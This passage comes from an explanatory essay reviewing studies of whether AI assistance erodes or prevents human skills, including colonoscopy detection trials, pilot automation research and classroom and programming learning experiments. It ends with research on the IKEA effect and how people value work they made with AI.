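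An obvious candidate for the unrelated cause is the suspension of Poland's national screening programme on January 1, 2022. The centres used the freed time to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. The study had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The patients may also have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture, and the reason for the colonoscopy is unknown for more than a third of them.

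The drop was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Rates that are unusually high partly by luck tend to be closer to average in the next period. Data from a few similar centres without AI would have shown how much detection fell even where AI wasn't introduced.

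Even if AI caused the drop, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors were practising nearly as much as before. They did 648 unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, not counting the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, some of which were also unaided. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also attribute the drop to lower motivation and focus, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI to mark the screen may keep waiting when it is off.

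If AI does make doctors worse on days when they work without it, many trials have overstated its benefits, because they compared results with AI to results without it that AI had already made worse. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 42 US veterans' facilities that got AI with 97 that were still waiting for it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. AI therefore improved the overall result there, unlike in Poland. The comparison doesn't show how well the doctors would have done if the AI had then been switched off.

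### Later studies in Japan and Norway

Okumura and colleagues installed AI in half of the examination rooms at one Japanese centre and tracked adenoma detection from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports results for 4,712 patients, half examined with AI and half without, matched so that the two groups were similar. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed improved even when working without it, and the rest stayed about the same.

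As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, so the opposite result is informative, but it does not prove that AI is harmless. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill, and every doctor was exposed to AI, so there was again no comparison group. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

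*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, raises a different concern. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. The letter attributes this to AI drawing attention to tiny growths that hardly matter. That would be a serious problem while doctors are using AI, but it would not show that their skills decay. A large cancer is also hard to overlook, so it is at least as likely that sicker patients happened to be examined without AI.

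*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, which followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
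|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. A drop as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The last column averages over several months, so a bad first week without AI might not show in it.

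A bigger weakness is that AI didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool, and some complained about its sounds. If they mostly ignored it, they kept searching as they always had and had no reason to lose the skill. The study shows that having AI available for a few months does little lasting harm to experts, but it can't show what happens to those who come to depend on it.

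Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference between their result and the Polish one. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, and the effect may disappear once the AI is permanently removed. This explanation fits a change of habits better than a loss of ability. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians only in the Polish study. Budzyń and two colleagues have described their own study as a source of hypotheses for better trials to test.

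### Which skills fade fastest

All these colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years, and some skill losses may take longer to appear. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on automated software (without AI) for more than a decade. Unlike the Polish doctors, they had stopped practising, and when they lost the software they could no longer do several routine tasks.

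Both the accountants and the pilots had trouble knowing what to do next. A pilot navigating without a computer has to remember where the aircraft is in a sequence of steps, and nothing in the cockpit alerts them to a skipped step. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. In hand-flying, by contrast, the needle moves as soon as the aircraft drifts, so even a pilot who is out of practice can see the error and correct it.

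Pilots also tend to *overlearn* hand-flying, meaning they keep practising long after they can first do it. This makes the skill last longer, and eventually they no longer have to think about it. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer advised regulators in 1971 that well-learned hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, but that cognitive skills need more frequent practice however well the pilot learned them.

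That rule has exceptions. Boet and colleagues (2011), cited by Casner and colleagues, found that doctors kept a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. People may retain a short procedure they have rehearsed as a whole better than the ability to diagnose a fault they have never seen.

### What practice keeps a skill alive

Practice has to include the part of the job the machine normally does. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they sometimes turned off the autopilot to stay sharp, but only two ever also turned off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. With the display on, a pilot practises moving the controls while the computer still works out where to go. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to maintain the skill of reading the instruments. None of the 16 practised navigating without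 the computer, the task they did worst.

Practice also has to be varied. Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instruments during their airline's regular training, but they handled the three failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to recognise those but don't learn to diagnose new ones. An accounting firm that wanted its staff to stay able to find errors would do better to give them different faulty accounts each time.

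Cheap simulators may be good enough for practising navigation and diagnosis, which don't depend on the feel of the controls. For hand-flying, Haslbeck and Hörmann recommend targeted training, or letting long-haul pilots fly more short-haul routes, where they land more often. Their study found a link between recent practice and precision, but it did not move any pilots to new routes to see whether they improved.

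Following the machine's work closely might also help. A pilot could, for example, estimate when the aircraft should start to descend before looking at the computer's answer. In the simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to deal with the false airspeed readings (0.76). But people who pay attention may be better pilots anyway, and both figures are rough because there were 16 participants. Casner and colleagues were also unsure whether people can learn to keep paying attention to a machine that almost never fails.

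In medicine, the usual proposal is for doctors to work without AI from time to time. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend this in a letter about the Polish study, as does *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European transplant society. Neither offers evidence that it works. The Polish centres were in effect already doing it, since their AI was off for nearly half of the colonoscopies, yet they reported a decline. The Japanese centre did much the same and reported no decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

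Unaided days may fail partly because they give doctors no feedback. A doctor who misses a growth usually never finds out, whereas a pilot who flies badly can see the mistake on the instruments. A clinic could record unaided examinations and run the AI on the recordings afterwards to show doctors what they missed. This is a guess that none of these studies tested.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible for a whole department, but a hospital would learn little about one doctor this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before the change and another 820 after it. Testing the doctor on a fixed set of recordings in which experts have already marked every growth would take only an afternoon, but it would measure only whether the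 doctor notices growths, not how well they handle the camera.

### When losing a skill does no harm

People have lost many skills to machines without much regret. Satellite navigation has made drivers worse at finding their own way, as Scientific American notes, but this hardly matters for most of them. A driver whose phone dies can borrow another or ask someone for directions, and the worst likely result is arriving late. Reading a paper map is nearly obsolete for motorists, but mountain rescue teams still need the skill because they work where phones have no signal.

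An airline pilot may need to recognise false airspeed readings only once in a career. But the autopilot relies on the same readings, so it can't be trusted at that moment either, and the crew can't stop to ask anyone. The pilots in the simulator remembered only part of the skill. At the first stall warning, 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Whether a skill is safe to lose therefore depends less on how often it is needed than on whether, when the machine fails, people can replace it or wait for it to work again.

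It also matters whether experts still use the skill while the AI is running. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors with AI may rightly spend less effort on watching for growths and more on getting every part of the bowel on camera. That would be a good trade if the AI detected every growth in view. But according to another letter published alongside theirs, AI may do less to help doctors find flat growths called serrated lesions, and it doesn't alert them when they have left part of the bowel unseen. A doctor who can no longer spot these lesions may miss them even when the AI is on.

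## Whether people learn skills while AI helps them

A doctor who trains with AI from the first week may never learn to spot flat growths. This failure to acquire a skill is harder to notice than skill decay because nothing gets worse. A trainee's unaided results can improve every month and still fall further behind what they would have been without the AI, so a clinic that compared trainees only with their own past results would miss the problem.

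People learn much of a skill by trying something, getting it wrong and finding out why. A trainee who decides that a shadow on a scan is an old scar, and then learns from the biopsy that it was a tumour, has a mistake to learn from. If the AI labels the shadow before the trainee has looked, the trainee finds out whether the AI was right, but not whether they would have judged the shadow correctly on their own.

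Some effort teaches nothing useful. While preparing the experiment on programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) noticed that people without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to the lesson, so the researchers added hints about these to the main study. An AI that removed only this kind of effort would leave more time for learning. AI harms learning when it also does the part that the exercise was supposed to teach.

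### Practice scores and exam scores

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised maths in the ordinary way, some with an open chatbot that would supply answers, and some with a guided tutor that gave hints designed by teachers. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports how the two AI groups compared with the pupils who had no AI:

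| | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils who practised with the open chatbot ended up worse at maths than those who practised in the ordinary way, while those who used the guided tutor ended up about the same, even though it more than doubled their practice scores. Both tools raised practice scores, so a school that looked only at those scores would have had reason to buy either one.

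Assisted scores are a poor measure of learning because they depend heavily on the AI. Suppose a pupil can solve 50% of the homework problems alone, the AI can solve 90%, and the pupil copies the AI's answers to 80% of the problems. The homework score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50, or 82%. If the pupil's own ability then falls to 40%, the score falls by only two points, to 80%. If the pupil also starts copying 85% of the answers, the score rises to 82.5%, slightly higher than before the pupil's ability fell.

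Employers can make the same mistake. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. A manager who had seen only the finished analyses might have concluded that the consultants had learned data science.

### What programmers learn from their errors

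Shen and Tamkin tested learning on the job with 52 people who had programmed in Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

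The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (*p* = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, though 4.15 points is 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing messages to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

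The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is finding and fixing faults in code. The median person without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one for the median person with AI. Many errors were misspelt names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for the result. To fix these, people had to learn how Trio works, which the quiz tested. Practice at fixing errors plausibly explains the gap, but the experiment didn't test this by varying the number of errors separately. If the explanation is right, new programmers who use AI get less practice at the skill they most need to check its code.

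Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and used that as the answer | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left all the code to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
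| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the other 12 about 69%, which is close to the average for people without AI. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, so simply spending longer on the task didn't help. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it.

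These differences are large, but the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Someone curious enough to ask how Trio works might have learned more than the others anyway. The randomised comparison shows that AI reduced learning on average. The table suggests how some people avoided this loss, but it doesn't show that copying them would have worked for the others.

### Answers, hints and giving up

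*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in total. Some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the control groups never had AI. GPT-5 had already been given the solutions to the fraction problems, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The table shows how people did on those three problems.

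| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass this test with the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so more weak performers stayed in the AI group. The second trial used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap was still significant, but the increase in skipping was not.

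Neither skipping a problem nor answering it wrong carried a penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a measure of persistence. They suggest that unaided work feels slower and more tiresome after people have been getting answers in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. But skipping accounts for at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even assuming the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped.

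The experiments show two ways AI help could keep people from learning a new skill, since the AI group got less practice and was then less willing to try. But the participants were adults who had presumably learned fractions at school, so the experiments don't show anyone failing to learn a new skill.

At the end of the second trial, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 189 who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems and skipped 13%. The 82 who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. These groups had not differed significantly on the initial test.

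That looks like good evidence for hints, but the results of the remaining 37 people are a reason for caution. They said they hadn't used the AI at all, yet they solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Ignoring an AI probably doesn't teach people more about fractions than not having one. More likely, these people were unusually able or determined in a way that didn't show in their results on three easy problems at the start. People who asked for hints may also have been more determined than people who asked for answers.

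### Thinking before asking

One way to avoid this difficulty is to randomly vary the penalty for using help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes at the start and again at the end. In the 20 minutes between, one group still had no help, while the other two could click for simulated "AI help", which always gave the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one of the groups with help and 0.18 in the other.

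All three groups improved. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The people with the easiest access to help improved least, as would be expected if help kept them from acquiring skill. However, the difference between cheap help and none could easily be due to chance, and final accuracy was the same in all three groups. The clearest sign of a disadvantage was speed, since people who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle at the end, compared with 92 for people who had had none.

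Wu and colleagues also used people's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed at the end. The predictions were too high for people who had bought help and too low for people who hadn't. An employer who judged trainees by their assisted work would also overestimate how well they work alone, probably by more, because most AI tools give far more help than one position at a time.

People who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before first asking for help learned more, but the number of requests had no relation to learning. One extra minute of work before asking, out of the 20, went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The result is statistically fragile, and it is only a correlation because people chose how long to think before asking. It makes sense, though, because someone who has worked on a puzzle for two minutes can see which of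 their assumptions a revealed position rules out, while someone who asks immediately just has one fewer object to place.

### Cases where people learned with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found, by contrast, that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and about two-thirds of that half did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

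The test had only five questions, so the gain of 6.7 points is about a third of a question. Students with AI broke the rules more often during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. With AI, students spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so here the AI seems to have freed time for the part of the task that taught them most.

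The benefits depended on what students asked AI to do. About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and their test scores were still higher a week later. About a third mainly had it do the work. Their essays were better than they would have been without AI, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote another essay without it.

The best-known evidence that people learn at work while using AI comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), who studied 5,172 customer support agents. An AI suggested replies during live conversations, and agents with access to it resolved 15% more issues per hour. Tsipursky reports that when the system went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. The newer ones had also begun to communicate more like the best agents. Accidental outages at one firm are weaker evidence than a planned test, but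 the agents were doing their real job and had no chance to prepare.

Professional Go players have also improved since 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the best players. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and tried new ones more often. The study had no comparison group, because the programs became available to the whole profession, and some of the improvement may come from memorised openings. Even so, the players made these better moves in games where they couldn't consult a program.

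### Why the results differ

Answers do more harm than hints in several of these studies, but the support agents, who received complete replies, are an exception. A suggested reply is an example of the skill the agent needs, so an agent who reads a good way to calm an angry customer can use it again. By contrast, being told that the answer is 3/8 teaches a pupil nothing to use on the next problem. The undergraduates were like the agents, since an explanation of gene editing contains the knowledge that the test required. Someone choosing an AI tool for learners could therefore ask whether its output shows the method or only the result.

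Learners often benefit from trying first, because the AI's output then serves as feedback on their attempt rather than as a ready-made answer. A trainee radiologist could write down a finding, then compare it with the AI's and then with the biopsy result, which gives two chances to discover a mistake. Committing to a finding first seemed to reduce how much AI helped clinicians, but a trainee may reasonably accept slightly worse readings now in return for better ones later, provided a senior doctor checks them. Trying first isn't always necessary. Two of the programmers had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the code, and they got the highest quiz scores, though two people are too few to prove much.

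People also need feedback to learn. A support agent who changes the AI's suggestion sees how the customer responds. In the fraction experiments, people saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, but those who submitted the AI's answers were rarely wrong, so they got little feedback to learn from.

People's incentive to learn also differed between studies. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told people to finish as fast as they could, and people in the fraction experiments were paid whether or not they solved anything. Copying made sense under those conditions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance affected their pay. Wu and colleagues charged for help and paid slightly more per puzzle in the final phase, and 33 of the 82 people who could have bought help never did. Go professionals perhaps have the strongest incentive, since they make their living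 from games they play without AI.

All four explanations fit the evidence, but no experiment here tested them separately. The experiment in Turkey comes closest, because it compared an open chatbot with a guided tutor for the same kind of pupils in the same subject. Its results favour giving hints over giving answers, but the guided tutor still taught no more than ordinary practice. Other tutors may do better. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, cite an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an interactive class.

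### From minutes to careers

Most of these experiments gave people AI for less than an hour, and several tested them only in the same session. Experiments this short can't show whether a loss of skill would fade or grow. A loss that appears after 35 minutes might disappear by itself, since a programmer who used Trio every day would probably run into the same errors within a few weeks, with or without an assistant. But it might also grow, because new skills depend on old ones. A pupil who never masters fractions, for example, will struggle with algebra.

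Strömberg and colleagues studied a much longer period, combining up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils with a survey of when each had started using AI. After six months of use, homework scores were up by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly exams without AI were down by 20%. The drop in monthly exam scores was small in the first month and took about six months to develop fully. The drop in entrance exam scores took two years to develop fully, reaching 24% for high school and 18% for university.

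About 81% of the AI users appeared to be having AI do their homework, because they finished it faster than the fastest pupils without AI and still got high marks. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* adds that pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, while those who used it for five or more hours lost 30%.

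These pupils had a strong reason to learn, since the university entrance exam alone decides who gets a place. Most of them still seem to have had AI do their homework. An exam two years away may do little to motivate pupils when homework is due.

The study was not randomised. Strömberg and colleagues compared changes in scores between pupils who took up AI and pupils who never did, assuming that both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way. By June 2025, only about a fifth of pupils had never used AI, and they may have been unusual. Pupils might also start using AI because they were losing interest in school, and use it more as their interest faded. This would produce falling scores, short homework times and a link with hours of use even if AI itself did little harm.

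The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A 20% fall in monthly scores is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original ranking to roughly the bottom 8%. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging across subjects makes scores less spread out, and that the effect within a single subject is about half as large. That would still put the pupil in about the bottom quarter, which is a large drop for a change in homework to cause when pupils spend all day at school. The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size, because the randomised experiment in Turkey also found better results in practice and worse results in exams.

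Riley (2026), in *The 50 Percent Problem*, treats the Chinese results as rigorous evidence that AI substantially harms learning. A study of this kind doesn't justify that much confidence, but Riley is right that there is little better evidence. A Stanford review he cites covered more than 800 studies of AI in education and found only 20 that could establish cause and effect.

There is even less evidence about working life. The experiments support only the claim that people who let AI do an exercise for them are often less able to do the next one alone. The school data make it likely that this effect can build up over months. Neither shows what happens over five years to a junior programmer, who will also learn from colleagues, customers and broken software. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chatbot, but they expect AI agents to do more harm because agents write and test whole programs, leaving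 a beginner even less to do.

A firm could find out more by randomly assigning half of its trainees to do certain kinds of work without AI for the first year, then testing all the trainees without AI after one year and again after three. The trial would need about 780 trainees, 390 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Few firms hire that many people for the same job in a year, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

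## The IKEA effect and the choice of AI systems

Few firms will run a trial that large. Most judge an AI arrangement by asking the people who work in it whether the results are good, and those people usually helped produce them. People tend to value a thing more if they helped make it. Psychologists call this the *IKEA effect*, after the company whose customers assemble their own furniture. If it extends to work done with AI, people may rate joint work highly because they helped produce it, even when dividing the task or leaving it to the AI would give a better result.

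### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named the IKEA effect. In a study of 52 students, some assembled a plain black storage box from a kit, while others inspected a ready-made one. Everyone then bid on their box. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Because a bid affected whether students bought the box but not what they paid, their best strategy was to bid exactly what it was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average, and the others bid 48 cents. Builders also liked their boxes more, rating them 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the others.

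In another experiment, people in a student centre folded a paper frog or crane and then bid 23 cents for it on average. Outsiders who did not know who had folded each piece, or what the folder had bid, offered 5 cents for these pieces and 27 cents for origami by experts. The amateurs therefore valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued expert work. People may simply want to keep what they have made, so a high bid need not be a mistake. But 14 other students who folded cranes also had to guess what the average student at their university would bid, and they guessed 21 cents. If outsiders would again have offered about 5 cents, these students greatly overestimated how much others would value their cranes.

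The researchers then gave pairs of students small Lego sets, such as a helicopter or a dog. Each student made sealed bids for their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set paid what they had bid and took the set home.

| What the students did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received a ready-made set | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
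| Built the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built their set and left it intact bid significantly more for it than for their partner's. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the test comparing the three gaps in bids only just reached significance.

Finally, 39 students worked on storage boxes, and some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who had to stop bid 59 cents. An unfinished box is worth less to anybody, but these students had all the pieces and little left to do. The experiment had no group with a ready-made box, so it can't show whether unfinished work earned a smaller premium or none.

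These experiments help separate the IKEA effect from similar biases. People often value a thing more merely because they own it, but the students who took their Lego apart had as much claim to it as the others and had handled it for longer. Under *effort justification*, people persuade themselves that anything they worked for must be worth having, so the students who did the extra work of taking the set apart should have valued it more. People may also like what they make because it suits their taste, but nobody could customise a black storage box. The Lego comparison isn't perfect, since a pile of bricks is less appealing than a finished helicopter, even to someone who could rebuild it in minutes.

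Norton and colleagues open their paper with a popular story about cake mixes, which supposedly met resistance in the 1950s until manufacturers let housewives add an egg. The story is poor evidence for the IKEA effect. The American firm P. Duff and Sons had already patented a mix for use with fresh eggs in 1935 (patent reproduced in Medical Xpress, 2019). Fresh eggs also made better cakes (99% Invisible, *The IKEA Effect*), so taste could explain any rise in sales. Norton and colleagues acknowledge that there were probably several reasons.

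### How large the effect is and what causes it

The original experiments were small, but many others have followed. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants. In the 45 that measured valuation, makers valued the product 0.57 standard deviations more than non-makers did, close to the gap for the storage boxes in the original experiments. But small studies with weak results seemed to be missing, and a standard correction for this lowered the average to 0.38 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.51). The average maker values the product more than about 72% of non-makers do if the effect is 0.57, and more than about 65% do if it is 0.38. The correction is rough when studies differ as much as these did, but a moderate effect probably remains.

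Psychologists disagree about the cause. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012) argue in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* that people place a higher value on something they have finished because finishing it makes them feel competent. In their experiments, feelings of competence statistically accounted for the builders' higher bids. This explanation fits the low bids for unfinished boxes, since people who have to stop halfway have little reason to feel competent.

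The main alternative explanation is *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a thing is "mine", whoever legally owns it. Sarstedt and colleagues favoured this explanation in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017), in which people made bracelets. In the 13 studies in Pelled's analysis that measured felt ownership, the effect on value was larger where making the product had raised felt ownership more. Pelled suspects that effort may trigger a sense of ownership, which then makes people value the product more. Comparisons between studies can't establish this, because studies that raised felt ownership more may also have used more attractive products.

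Experiments on children complicate both explanations. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) had children build foam monsters from kits. Five- and six-year-olds valued the monster they had built more than an identical one, but three- and four-year-olds did not. Playing with a monster or drawing it did not have this effect. Attaching ten pieces instead of five made no difference, which counts against effort justification. Children also still valued their own monster more when the researchers had told them in advance that it would stay on the museum wall.

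That last result rules out the expectation of taking the monster home as an explanation, but a child can still think of a monster on a museum wall as "mine". The test of effort was also weak, because sticking on five more foam pieces takes a six-year-old little effort. Marsh and colleagues suggest that what people make becomes part of how they see themselves. This idea is compatible with both competence and felt ownership, and it is hard to test separately from them.

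How the IKEA effect applies to AI depends on its cause. If people value what they make because it proves their competence, the effect should weaken as the AI does more of the difficult work. If feeling ownership is enough, people might become attached to a picture after choosing its subject and rejecting a few versions, or to a software agent after naming it and writing its instructions.

Sharing the work with another person need not reduce the premium, at least among children. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) put 128 British and Indian children in pairs. Half of the pairs built a monster together, and in the other half each child built their own. In both conditions and both countries, the children valued their creations over identical copies. The researchers had expected shared work to weaken the effect among the British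 children.

In some of the older experiments, people pressed a button and a 3D printer made the object, which is roughly like prompting an AI. The average effect in seven such studies was 0.34, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.71. People may value an object more after starting the machine that made it, but these studies can't rule out that pressing the button has no effect on how much they value it.

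### Pictures and stories made with AI

*The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 174 people in Germany created images with generative AI. People valued the images more when they had put more effort into the collaboration. The experiment measured how much the makers valued their own images, so it doesn't show that outsiders would have found them better. Unlike with the storage boxes, extra work could also change the product, because someone who works longer on an image may get closer to the one they wanted. The higher valuations could therefore reflect both the IKEA effect and a better fit to the maker's taste.

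*The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration* (Nemeth and Czuprak, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people who had helped to make a text with ChatGPT liked it better and would have paid more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT and would have paid more for the application. Earlier studies had not found the effect in text generation, and Nemeth and Czuprak deliberately combined every condition known to encourage it. Their trial therefore shows that the effect can occur with AI-assisted text, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

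The higher price for ChatGPT is the finding most relevant to choosing an AI system. Someone who is proud of a text they have just written may give the tool some of the credit, so an employee who tries two writing assistants might prefer the one that involved them more, even if the other writes better.

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people each produce four very short stories, three with AI and one without. The researchers set the length of the prompts, and participants rated on seven-point scales how strongly they felt that each story was theirs and how mentally demanding the work had been.

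| What people wrote | Mental demand | Felt ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of three words | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| The whole story, 150 to 200 words | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Longer prompts made people feel more ownership, as the IKEA effect would suggest. But the last two rows show that effort alone can't explain ownership. Writing the longest prompt was about as demanding as writing the story, yet people felt much less ownership of the result, in which the AI had replaced their sentences with its own. Unlike the children who built a monster together, these writers seem to have felt that sharing the work made it less theirs.

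*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) describes a later pair of experiments that made short prompts tiresome to submit. People could write a longer prompt, of up to 150 words, or else hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times. With an ordinary button, the median prompt was 15 words and the median ownership score was 28 out of 100. The medians were 35 words and 41 points with the hold-down button, and 49 words and 47.5 points with the slider.

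People's sense of ownership was more closely related to how hard they had worked than to how much they had written. One participant felt slightly more connected to the story after having to work for it by moving a slider. In the second experiment, suggestions from an AI helped people write over 100 more words but did not raise their sense of ownership any further. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase in ownership may have come from practice or growing interest in the task. Even so, the result suggests that a software company could make users feel more attached to their work by making its product take more effort to use. Neither pair of experiments measured what people would pay for their stories or had anyone judge the stories' quality.

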